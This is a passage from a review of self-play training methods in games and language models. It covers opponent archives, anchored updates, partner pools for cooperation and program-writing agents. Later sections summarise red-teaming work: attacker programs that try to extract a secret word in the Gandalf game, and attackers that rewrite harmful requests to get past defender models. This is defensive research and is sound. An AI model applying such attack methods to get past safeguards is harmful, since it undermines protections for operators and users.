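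In rock-paper-scissors, the latest strategy under fictitious play is always an extreme one, such as "always paper". A penalty for moving away from an anchor strategy makes a large change worthwhile only if the gain is also large. If the anchor is near the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, even a weak penalty would stop a nearly optimal agent from switching to "always paper" for a gain of 0.01 points per round.

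### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent, a method from 2023, combines an anchor with a limit on the size of each update. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give its rule for choosing the next policy:

π_{t+1} = argmax over π of [ E q(A) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t) ].

E q(A) is the average value of the actions A that policy π would choose. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The second term pulls the policy towards the anchor ρ, called a magnet, and the third keeps it close to the current policy π_t. A larger α strengthens the magnet, and a larger η allows bigger updates.

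A magnet that never moves leaves a permanent error. Take the version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock's win over scissors is worth 2, and use the even mixture as the magnet. The results after the policy has settled are:

| Strength of magnet (α) | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 39% | 24% | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 23% | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium of the original game | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |

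*NashDreamer* (2026), which builds on DeepNash's method, describes the same difference in guarantees. DeepNash's loop provably converges to a Nash equilibrium because it keeps replacing the reference, whereas magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to reach only the equilibrium of the penalised game. Weakening the magnet over time reduces the error but requires smaller steps. In the disc game, a simple gradient step of size η brings the learner closer to its resting point only if η is less than 2α/(1 + α²), which is 0.8 when α = 0.5 but only about 0.1 when α = 0.05.

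This pairing of penalty and step size is central to Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) present in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Training starts with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduces both. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train, compared with millions for earlier industrial efforts. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that the program would not adapt and earned more for each win. These conditions made the match a harder test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games. Ataraxos also guesses the hidden pieces and looks ahead before each move, so its training method explains only part of the result.

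The guarantees for simpler learners are weaker. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that self-play with a policy gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities in small steps, can approach the equilibrium of a penalised game. The guarantee covers the best version produced during training, which may not be the last, so a designer would have to save snapshots and find the best one to benefit from it.

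### A running average as the anchor

An even mixture of all actions is a poor anchor when most are useless, because it keeps pulling the learner back towards the useless ones. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) instead anchors the learner to a running average of its own past weights. As the learner stops choosing bad actions, their probability under the anchor gradually falls too, while the anchor still reflects strategies from recent cycles.

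One test used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player chooses a move by walking to a square on a grid and forfeits if it doesn't arrive in time. Most sequences of steps end in a forfeit. The learner converged within 2 million steps when its anchor was the running average, but made no progress for about 7 million steps when its anchor was the even mixture and the penalty steadily weakened. Across nine games, with 24 runs per method, the running average led to lower exploitability in most cases. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, where every move is useful, the methods performed about equally well by the end.

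In the disc game, the learner spiralled outwards when its opponent was a running average of its past positions. If the learner instead trains against its latest copy and uses that average as an anchor, with a penalty for moving away from it, the learner spirals inwards. This holds for any positive penalty and any memory length, because an anchor that lags behind the learner slows it down.

### The 2025 comparison

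Rudolph and colleagues tested whether ordinary policy gradient methods, trained against their latest copy, could match methods designed for games with hidden information. They compared seven algorithms:

- NFSP, based on fictitious play
- PSRO, based on the double oracle method
- ESCHER, based on counterfactual regret minimisation
- R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash
- PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and magnetic mirror descent, the three ordinary policy gradient methods

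The five games were a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each has millions of situations that a player can tell apart, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em, but is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

For each algorithm in each game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds, then reran the best five with ten new seeds. This made 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 final runs, each lasting 10 million steps.

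The three ordinary policy gradient methods did best overall, with about equal results. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO and ESCHER were mostly far behind. In the hidden-move version of tic-tac-toe, where the worst possible exploitability is 1, only a tenth of PSRO's settings got below 0.79, and the median was 0.99. Giving each best response about 20 times as many training games made PSRO's results worse, perhaps because it could then add fewer policies within the same budget. In a separate check, opponents trained to beat magnetic mirror descent in the same game gained about 0.14 on average, though a perfect opponent could have gained more.

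Imperfect training does not fully explain the poor results of the older approaches. When Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses, its exploitability after 512 rounds was still 0.10 in hidden-move tic-tac-toe and 0.29 in a variant where a player loses a turn by choosing an occupied square. A form of counterfactual regret minimisation reached 0.0004 in both games.

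The three learners that succeeded without an archive all used an entropy bonus, which works much like an anchor to the even mixture. They did best with a bonus of 0.05 to 0.2, whereas the standard software packages set it between 0 and 0.01. Earlier researchers may therefore have dismissed latest-copy self-play because they used settings designed for single-agent problems. Patwa's results are consistent with this. Raising PPO's bonus from 0 to 0.05 increased its win rate against Smart from 37.1% to 43.5%, and this 6.4-point gain is more than twice the difference between training against the latest copy and training against snapshots.

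Rudolph and colleagues say their results support a hypothesis but do not prove it. Four of the five games are similar, and longer training or different settings could change the ranking. They also tested the 2016 version of NFSP and the 2017 version of PSRO, leaving out dozens of later variants.

So far, replies have refined the conclusion more than overturned it. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better results for the policy gradient methods after further tuning, and proposes another policy gradient method. Its comparison doesn't include NFSP or PSRO, so it doesn't help answer the question about archives. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) objects that PPO isn't guaranteed to converge in self-play and may produce a highly exploitable strategy.

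The fighting game tested by McDonald and colleagues is the clearest counterexample, since agents trained with snapshots beat both the anchored agents and those trained against only the latest copy. McDonald and colleagues also point out that a player choosing at random performs the game's directional special attack only about 0.001% of the time, and that anchoring may make the attack even harder to learn because its penalty keeps play close to random. A more conclusive test would compare well-tuned anchored learners with the newer archive methods. Rudolph and colleagues have released their software for measuring exploitability, partly so that others can run such tests.

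## Do snapshots of past partners help agents that must cooperate?

Snapshots of past partners can help an agent cooperate with new partners if the snapshots come from several independent training runs. Snapshots vary in skill across stages of training and in conventions across runs. An archive of only the agent's own past versions can do harm, because it may keep the agent using a poor convention.

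### Why the zero-sum guarantee lapses

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so if there are several equilibria, each player can pick one without consulting the other. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* that in other games this guarantee holds only if all players follow the same equilibrium.

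Two people who meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right. Each convention is an equilibrium, but a person who keeps left collides with one who keeps right. Averaging past play, which Robinson's theorem justifies only in zero-sum games, does not help, because someone who keeps left half the time and right the other half collides in half of all encounters, whoever the other person is.

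Self-play also produces less variety when the players' interests coincide. In a zero-sum game, the opponent keeps exploiting the learner's habits, which forces the learner to try new things. In a cooperative game, neither player has a reason to explore once they have found a convention that works, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Separate runs can therefore settle on incompatible conventions, which is one cause of the joint policy correlation that Lanctot and colleagues measured.

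### Shapley's three-by-three game

Lloyd Shapley's game of 1964 shows that fictitious play can cycle forever. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives this version, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The row player scores by matching the column player's number. The column player scores by choosing the next number up from the row player's, with 1 following 3. Their interests partly coincide because both want to avoid the three cells where neither scores. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time.

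Suppose both players start with 1, then choose the best reply to the other's average past play, repeating their last move in a tie. Play cycles through the six cells in which somebody scores: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 1), then (1, 1) again. It stays in each cell for a stretch of rounds, and the first eight stretches last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. In the long run, each stretch is about 47% longer than the one before. In rock-paper-scissors, each stretch is only two rounds longer than the last, so a single stretch has less and less effect on the average. Here the effect doesn't fade, so each number's share of a player's past moves keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

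The cycle does not depend on the exact payoffs. According to *Preference graphs* (2025), Shapley's proof covers every game that keeps each player's ranking of the outcomes. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) adds that the equilibrium is unstable, so play starting near it spirals away to the six-cell cycle, and that replicator dynamics also end up in this cycle.

Players can score more when fictitious play fails to converge. In the cycle they score 1 point between them in every round, compared with an average of 2/3 at the equilibrium. Fictitious play does converge from certain starting points, as *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) notes, but the players can then do worse. If they start in one of the three cells where nobody scores and break ties in matching ways, they visit only those three cells, so neither ever scores even though their average strategies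 approach the equilibrium.

Fictitious play still converges in many games that are not zero-sum. *Preference graphs* lists games with two options per player, potential games, and dominance-solvable games, where repeatedly deleting inferior options leaves only one outcome. In a potential game, a single function tracks what any player gains by switching options, so games in which everyone receives the same payoff are potential games. Even in these games, convergence can be extremely slow. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, constructed two-player games with identical payoffs in which the number of rounds needed to converge grows exponentially with the number of options.

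### An archive that preserves the worse convention

Even when play converges, it may reach the wrong equilibrium. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare.

Suppose an agent trains against an archive sampled evenly, and a share s of the snapshots hunt stag. Stag pays 4s on average and hare pays 3, so stag is the better answer only if s is above 3/4. If the archive starts with ten hare-hunting snapshots and the designer adds n that hunt stag, the condition is

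n/(n + 10) > 3/4, or n > 30.

With exactly 30, the two choices tie. The reverse change takes far fewer snapshots. Adding four hare-hunting snapshots to an archive of ten stag hunters is enough to make hare the better choice.

A learner that always plays its best response would never create those 31 stag-hunting snapshots. Against ten hare hunters it hunts hare, so it adds an eleventh to the archive. Once the archive holds 100 hare hunters, it would take more than 300 stag hunters to make hunting stag the best response. The archive prevents drift, but it does so by preserving a convention that gives each player a payoff of 3 instead of 4. PSRO would stop immediately, because no policy does better than hunting hare against a partner who hunts hare.

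Latest-copy self-play doesn't find the stag by itself either, but it can keep hunting stag if exploration or a designer's intervention happens to turn the current version into a stag hunter. Its latest copy then hunts stag too, and the reward for stag is 4. If the learner instead plays its latest copy in half its games and old hare hunters in the rest, the average reward for stag is only 2, so the learner goes back to hare. With 80% of games against the latest copy, the share used in OpenAI Five, the average would be 3.2 and the learner would keep hunting stag.

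### PSRO with correlated equilibria

Marris and colleagues adapted PSRO to games with many equilibria by computing one joint distribution for all players instead of a separate mixture for each. Their example is two drivers at a junction who can go or wait. In one Nash equilibrium, each driver independently goes with probability 1/11, so both wait 83% of the time and they crash 0.8% of the time. A joint distribution can do better by working like a traffic light, so that one driver goes while the other waits.

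In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution and privately sends each player their own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by choosing a different action. In Shapley's game, the device could draw with equal probability from the six cells in which a player scores. If the row player is told to choose 1, the column player has been told 1 or 2 with equal probability. The row player then expects 1/2 from choosing 1 or 2 and nothing from choosing 3, so has no reason to disobey. The same is true of the column player. Each player averages 1/2, compared with 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium.

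Joint PSRO (JPSRO) runs the same loop as PSRO, but its meta-strategy is a correlated equilibrium σ over combinations of archived policies. For each policy that σ might recommend to a player, JPSRO trains a best response to the distribution of the other players' policies given that recommendation. It stops when no player can gain by switching to one of these best responses.

A simpler version trains one response per player and reaches a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which players decide whether to obey before hearing the recommendation. Marris and colleagues prove that both versions converge, though possibly only after exponentially many steps. Since a game usually has many correlated equilibria, they propose choosing the one that spreads probability most evenly. This is the equilibrium that maximises 1 − Σσ(a)², where σ(a) is the probability of combination a, and it is always unique.

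They tested the simpler version on small games with exact best responses. In Trade Comm, where two players with identical payoffs must find a compatible trade, it reached the highest possible total payoff, while the mixtures normally used in PSRO did not. But an equilibrium can still be a poor outcome, and JPSRO would also stop at hare in the stag hunt if the archive contained only hare. The players must also share the device and agree on its distribution, so the method does not prepare an agent to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

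### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, addressed that problem with Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). They first trained 32 partners separately by self-play, changing only the random seed, and kept three snapshots of each: one from before training, one from when it first reached half its final score, and one from the end. They then froze all 96 snapshots and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn evenly from the pool.

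Different seeds supply different conventions, since one run may learn to pass on the left and another on the right. Snapshots from one run mostly share a convention but differ in skill, and they require no extra training. Unlike the archives in fictitious self-play, the pool contains no past versions of the agent that learns from it.

The test was a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. FCP did better than self-play, than a group of 32 agents trained together, and than an agent trained with a model of human players. To see what the snapshots contributed, Strouse and colleagues removed the two earlier ones from each run. They also tried varying the partners' network designs. The table gives average deliveries per game over five kitchens and five seeds:

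| Test partner | All snapshots | Final snapshots only | All snapshots, varied networks | Final snapshots only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model imitating humans | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier snapshots, deliveries made with a simulated human partner fell by more than half. Varied networks made up for part of the loss but added nothing when the earlier snapshots were present. The result for untrained partners is the least surprising, since a third of the full pool was untrained. Removing the snapshots also cut the pool from 96 partners to 32, so the smaller pool may account for part of the loss.

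In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with FCP agents delivered the most soups, and participants preferred FCP to every alternative. As before, removing the earlier snapshots significantly lowered the score. FCP agents also used the two available pots almost equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one.

### Later tests of partner archives

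Overcooked may not test conventions very well. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that agents in Overcooked mostly fail with new partners because they reach situations they never met in training. Adding such situations to training removed much of the problem. FCP's early snapshots may have helped largely because unskilled partners also lead an agent into unusual situations.

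Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners, training an agent only by self-play in a stream of randomly generated kitchens. When paired with people, the agent scored significantly higher than FCP in two kitchens, although only FCP had trained in them. FCP scored zero on 100 new layouts.

Varying the partners and varying the environment can work together. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained six partners across many kitchens, kept early, middle and late snapshots of each, and trained a new agent with all of them. The agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating its partner. In tests with 73 human participants, the agent achieved the highest scores, ahead of FCP and the method of Jha and colleagues.

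The snapshots seem to have taught the agent to judge skill. A simple classifier reading the agent's internal state could tell whether the agent's partner was an early, middle or late snapshot, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The people it classed as late snapshots reported the most experience with Overcooked. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but more often filled the other pot if its partner was less trained, to make sure at least one soup got made. The comparison with human partners does not separate the effect of the snapshots from the effects of the six seeds and the prediction task.

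Snapshots are much less useful when the seeds fail to supply different conventions. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, compared a pool of four finished self-play agents, the same four with two earlier snapshots each, and four partners that a language model wrote as programs. They tested the resulting agents with scripted partners that none had met. The figures are average team rewards over five runs:

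| Game | Final snapshots only | With earlier snapshots | Partners written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at one of four landmarks | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.70 |
| Collecting food together | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Hunting stags or rabbits | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.59 |
| Overcooked | 63 | 41 | 121 |

The earlier snapshots made no clear difference, and results in Overcooked varied widely between runs. In the landmark game, four self-play agents covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, and in one run all four chose the same landmark. In Overcooked, the self-play partners spent most of their time on onions, so the new agents almost never learned to load onions. The new agents scored zero with scripted partners that only served soup. Earlier snapshots of the self-play partners had the same habits but were less skilled.

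The hunting game resembles the stag hunt above, since one hunter can catch a rabbit but a stag needs two. With a partner that hunted only stags, agents trained on the snapshots scored 1.22, while those trained on the written partners scored 1.81. The agents trained on written partners also had the advantage of practising more with partners they found difficult, whereas FCP drew partners evenly. DeepMind's pool had 32 seeds instead of four, which may help explain why snapshots worked better there.

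A partner pool may also fail to stop free-riding, where an agent leaves the work to its partner. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, found that FCP performed poorly on their tasks despite needing substantially more computation than their own method. Their method trains each agent against a deliberately worsened version of its current partner, with a penalty that keeps the change plausible. An agent that relies on its partner to do everything then scores badly, so it has to contribute. They also report promising small-scale results with teams of language models, for which training a pool of partners would take a lot of computation.

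### Language models as partners

Language models can now write programs that cooperate with strangers without any partner archive. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, told models to write a program for OvercookedV2, a harder version of the game that Gessler and colleagues designed to test conventions. The models could revise the program after watching it play with itself, and they knew that it would have to work with independently written partners. These are average scores over six kitchens, and the game deducts points for some mistakes:

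| Method | With a copy of itself | With an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Self-play with added situations | 164 | 12 |
| FCP | 58 | 16 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |

Programs written by the three other models averaged between 156 and 176 when paired with partners from another run. Memorisation probably doesn't explain these scores, since GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six kitchens. With new partners, FCP did better than plain self-play, but its scores were low with every partner.

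Older language models often failed at much simpler tasks. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which. The first player can signal with a light for free or pay 5 to show the animal. A correct guess earns the team 10 and a wrong one loses it 10. Strangers have not agreed on what the light means, so the best choice is to pay. Gemini 3 Pro instead treated "on" as naturally meaning cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as meaning dog.

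Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from paying to show the animal about 75% of the time to only 5%, even though its copies did not reliably agree on what the light meant. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.2, paying far less often. Hayler and colleagues got the models to choose the safe option consistently by giving them all the same short text of general principles for coordinating with strangers.

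## Do archives of opponents work for language models and the programs they write?

Archives of past opponents reduce cycling and forgetting in work with language models, as they do in games. In one experiment, a language model wrote programs that fight each other. Testing each new program against the last ten champions instead of only the latest cut rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. The programs improved against unfamiliar opponents either way. In safety training, early attacks succeeded more than three times as often against a model trained without an archive of past attacks as against one trained with it. These two experiments come closest to isolating the effect of an archive, since most of the other systems below either train against current opponents or combine an archive with other changes.

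In self-play, a language model can write the competing programs while its own weights stay fixed, or it can be the player itself, in which case training changes its weights. In the first case, the archive holds programs. The model cannot forget anything because its weights are fixed, but a line of programs can still lose a skill if a new program leaves out the code for it.

### Evolving programs in Core War

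Core War is a 1984 programming game played inside a simulated computer. Players write short programs, called warriors, that try to crash each other, and the last one running wins. The computer's memory is a ring of 8,000 cells with one instruction in each. Code and data share this memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for their opponent's code before attacking.

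Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to evolve warriors in rounds:

1. Start with one warrior as the first champion.
2. Ask the language model to modify existing warriors, and run each new version in battles with the earlier champions.
3. Freeze the best new warrior, add it to the list of champions and return to step 2.

All the warriors in a battle share one memory, and at every time step those still running split a fixed reward equally. In a battle of N warriors over T steps, warrior i scores

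Σₜ (N/T) × aᵢ(t)/n(t),

where aᵢ(t) is 1 if warrior i is still running at step t and 0 otherwise, and n(t) is the number still running. In a two-way battle, a warrior that crashes its opponent halfway through scores 1.5, and the opponent scores 0.5. In a larger battle, a warrior can also score well by surviving while the others destroy one another. A new champion therefore does not have to beat every ancestor one-on-one.

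The language model is given a manual for the programming language and one warrior to improve, but not the opponents, so any adaptation to them comes from selecting the best results. To keep the search varied, Kumar and colleagues sorted warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best warrior of each type as a possible parent. Keeping only a single best warrior made results worse, especially in later rounds.

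### How much history did the warriors need?

Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, with no further rounds. Together, the evolved warriors beat or drew with 96% of the human-written set. On average, though, a single evolved warrior beat or drew with only 28%, so most were specialists.

The main experiment started runs from 96 different human-written warriors and varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. Each champion then fought 317 human-written warriors one-on-one, and its "generality" is the share of them that it beat or drew with.

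Lengthening the history from one champion to ten cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions by 77%. The rest may have remained partly because the larger battles did not directly reward one-on-one wins.

Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length. Even runs that trained only against the latest champion improved against opponents from outside the run, which training against ancestors does not guarantee. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a small set of opponents can favour general strategies as long as the set keeps changing. Later rounds also benefited from more search, which may explain some of the gain. One of the best warriors beat 80% of the human-written ones and drew with another 4%.

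Even in the runs with a history of one, each round's search began with all the past champions as possible parents, as it did at every history length. Old code could therefore return even when later programs in its line no longer had to fight it. The experiment isolates the value of past champions as opponents, but it does not test the effect of discarding them entirely. In Han and colleagues' StarCraft league, the archive also supplied both opponents and parents.

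Warriors from separate runs behaved more alike over time. Kumar and colleagues measured each warrior's behaviour by its scores against the human-written warriors, and the variation in these scores between runs shrank. The warriors' code did not converge, judging by numerical representations of its text. The researchers compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits by different genetic routes.

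The convergence was weak and visible only in data pooled from many runs. If the fitted curve is right, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed more slowly within each run, but this is partly built into the method, because adding one more champion to a long history makes little difference to the set of opponents.

### Archives as a source of ideas

A language model can read old programs as well as write opponents for them. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, used archives for both purposes and compared four methods:

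- Vanilla self-play keeps one program per side and asks the language model to improve it, given its result against the current opponent.
- Novelty search keeps every program that the model judges to be new, however badly it performs.
- Quality-diversity search also adds new kinds of program, but when two programs are similar, it keeps only the better one.
- The open-loop control asks the model for a new program without showing it any results.

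The two archive methods give the language model randomly chosen programs from both sides, their match result and some similar programs. Any benefit could therefore come from better opponents or from better examples.

Dharna and colleagues first tested the methods in a game of tag between a fast pursuer that turns slowly and a slower evader that can turn instantly. Each method produced 250 programs per side. The archive methods explored a wider range of strategies, and quality-diversity search was the only method with strong champions on both sides. But vanilla self-play produced the highest-rated evader, and the differences between champions were not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned good control algorithms from textbooks and public code, since even the open-loop method produced strong pursuers.

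Their second test was a password game called Gandalf. An attacking program tries to get a language model to reveal a secret word, and the defences become stricter over seven levels. All four methods beat the first two levels, and none beat the seventh, which combines earlier defences. The median win rates over four runs on the other levels were:

| Method | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
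|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| Novelty search | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% |
| Vanilla self-play | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Open loop | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

Feedback made more difference than an archive. Vanilla self-play beat the open-loop method by at least 45 percentage points on every level in the table, while quality-diversity search beat vanilla self-play by at most 30. The defences were fixed in this test, so the archives contained the attackers' earlier programs, not past opponents.

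Dharna and colleagues then used each method to write new defences and tested these against 18 successful attackers from the previous experiment. Within ten attempts, every method, including the open-loop one, had found defences that stopped all 18. The model could therefore fix known weaknesses without an archive, but this result does not show how the defences would do against new attacks, the kind that defeated the hardened Go programs.

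### PSRO with a language model as the programmer

PSRO normally trains a neural network against a mixture of archived policies. In *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play*, Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model write the new policy as a program. They used the game of checkers and started the archive with three programs written by the same model.

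In each round, the language model read the code of every program in the equilibrium mixture and wrote several programs to beat the mixture. The new program with the best win rate over 1,000 games joined the archive.

Over 20 runs, the original three programs' share of the equilibrium fell to about a quarter after five rounds, although they still made up three of the eight programs in the archive. Bachrach and colleagues therefore conclude that the newer programs were better. However, each newer program was the best of several attempts, which may account for some of the improvement. The comparison also includes no opponents from outside the archive, and no run in which each new program was written to respond only to the latest one.

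Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, did test their programs against outsiders. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write programs for matches of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, in which a program can look for patterns in its opponent's moves. After 20 rounds of PSRO, they tested the final mixture against 43 human-written programs, mostly from past competitions. The scores are wins minus losses per match, averaged over five runs:

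| Method | Average score against all 43 | Loss to the most difficult opponent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per round, no information about opponents | 135 | 614 |
| One attempt per round, with summaries of archived opponents | 130 | 67 |
| Repeated revision, with the code of five archived opponents | 160 | 38 |
| Standard PSRO with neural networks | −109 | 423 |

Summaries of archived opponents hardly changed the average score but cut the worst loss by almost 90%. This comparison shows that knowing about opponents helps, but a summary of only the latest program might also provide that benefit.

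Hennes and colleagues came closer to testing the archive when they varied which opponents the model saw. Showing it the five archived programs with the highest equilibrium probabilities generally worked better than showing it only those above a probability threshold. They suggest that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its probability on the most recent program, so with a threshold the model sees only one opponent and writes a narrow counter to it. Lanctot and colleagues had given low-probability policies a minimum share of training games for a similar reason.

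The quality of each new program mattered too. In repeated matches of Leduc hold'em, the final mixture lost by 19.6 to its hardest test opponent when the model wrote each program in one attempt. Repeated revision reduced the loss to 9.8, and a large evolutionary search reduced it to 4.4. Standard PSRO with neural networks lost by 58.4. There were only three test opponents, but one played a near-equilibrium strategy.

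### Training language models on games

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) used a fixed language model to propose actions in the party game Werewolf and trained a much smaller policy to choose among them. Training the language model directly would have taken far more data and computation. The smaller policy trained against a varied population to escape rock-paper-scissors cycles.

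Later systems do train the model itself, often against its latest copy. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. They wanted to improve general reasoning, so they tested it on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. When they instead trained the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, it reached only 39.7%.

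Their main problem with stability was neither cycling nor forgetting old opponents. After about 200 training steps, the model began to leave its written reasoning empty. Liu and colleagues prevented this by keeping a separate running average of the reward, b, for each role in each game:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R.

Here R is the reward from the latest game and α sets how slowly the average changes. The model learns from R − b, so it gets no credit for an advantage that comes with the role, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. Training against past opponents would not remove this source of noise. Cycling between game strategies may also matter less when the aim is to get better at mathematics.

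Self-play also did better than training against fixed opponents from Google and Mistral. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports a similar result for strategy games. One of its models trained against a fixed expert scored zero in five of six test games and above zero only in Kuhn poker. These comparisons favour a changing opponent over a fixed one, but they don't test whether past versions should be among the opponents.

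*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes a model that writes tasks for itself and solves them. Its opponent is again its latest copy, and a fixed copy of the starting model serves as an anchor.

Another option is to train several models against one another. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) compares ways of choosing opponents within a pool of eight. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was 87.8% when models gradually faced harder opponents and 86.1% when they favoured the hardest ones throughout. A model trained without the others scored 85.7%. The opponents were current peers rather than earlier versions, but the result points to the same weakness as in AlphaStar's default sampling rule, which is that the hardest opponent is not always the most useful.

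### Attackers and defenders in safety training

Safety training can also be a game between two language models. An attacker rewrites harmful requests to get past a defender, and the defender learns to refuse them while still answering harmless ones. Most of these systems use current opponents:

- In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both roles, so each side faces the latest copy.
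- *MAGIC* (2026) uses separate models and trains them in turn, each against a frozen copy of the other's current version.
- *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) follows a similar loop, with two attacker updates before each defender update.
- *CHASE* (2026) trains the attacker and defender in separate iterations, with each iteration starting from the checkpoints of the one before.
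- *Peer Pressure* (2026) trains whole populations of attackers and defenders at once, mainly for code security, so variety comes from contemporaries.

In *CHASE*, the average harm score on five attack methods kept out of training fell from 0.272 after the first iteration to 0.162 after the second and 0.115 after the third. A defender can therefore keep improving for at least three iterations without an archive. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) compares co-evolution to training against a fixed attacker. This comparison tests whether the attacker should adapt, but not whether the defender should revisit old attacks.

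Training only against the current opponent can also cause severe drift. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a *MAGIC* attacker on four defenders it had not trained against. The attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time before any training, 43.9% after 150 training steps and only 14.3% after 300, less than half its starting rate.

Yu and colleagues' own attacker improved from 63.5% to 67.7% over the same period, although it too trained only against the current defender. They credit a reward for using varied strategies. The reward uses a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of request, and is larger for successful attacks in cells the attacker has rarely used.

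Some systems keep an archive for the defender. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a growing bank of past attack prompts that starts with a public collection. The system also has a library of attack skills, so its overall results do not show what the bank contributes. Yu and colleagues list eight earlier methods of training attackers and defenders together. Five had no replay, and the other three kept a pool of starting prompts, a pool of personas or a buffer of past attacks.

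### What happened when the archive was removed

Yu and colleagues' archive stores the text of up to 4,000 successful past attacks, rather than snapshots of the models that wrote them. Reusing text takes much less computation than running a snapshot, but only a snapshot can produce new attacks. Each batch of defender training contains 64 new attacks and 32 from the archive.

The method records how often each archived attack has succeeded (s) and failed (f), and estimates its current chance of success as

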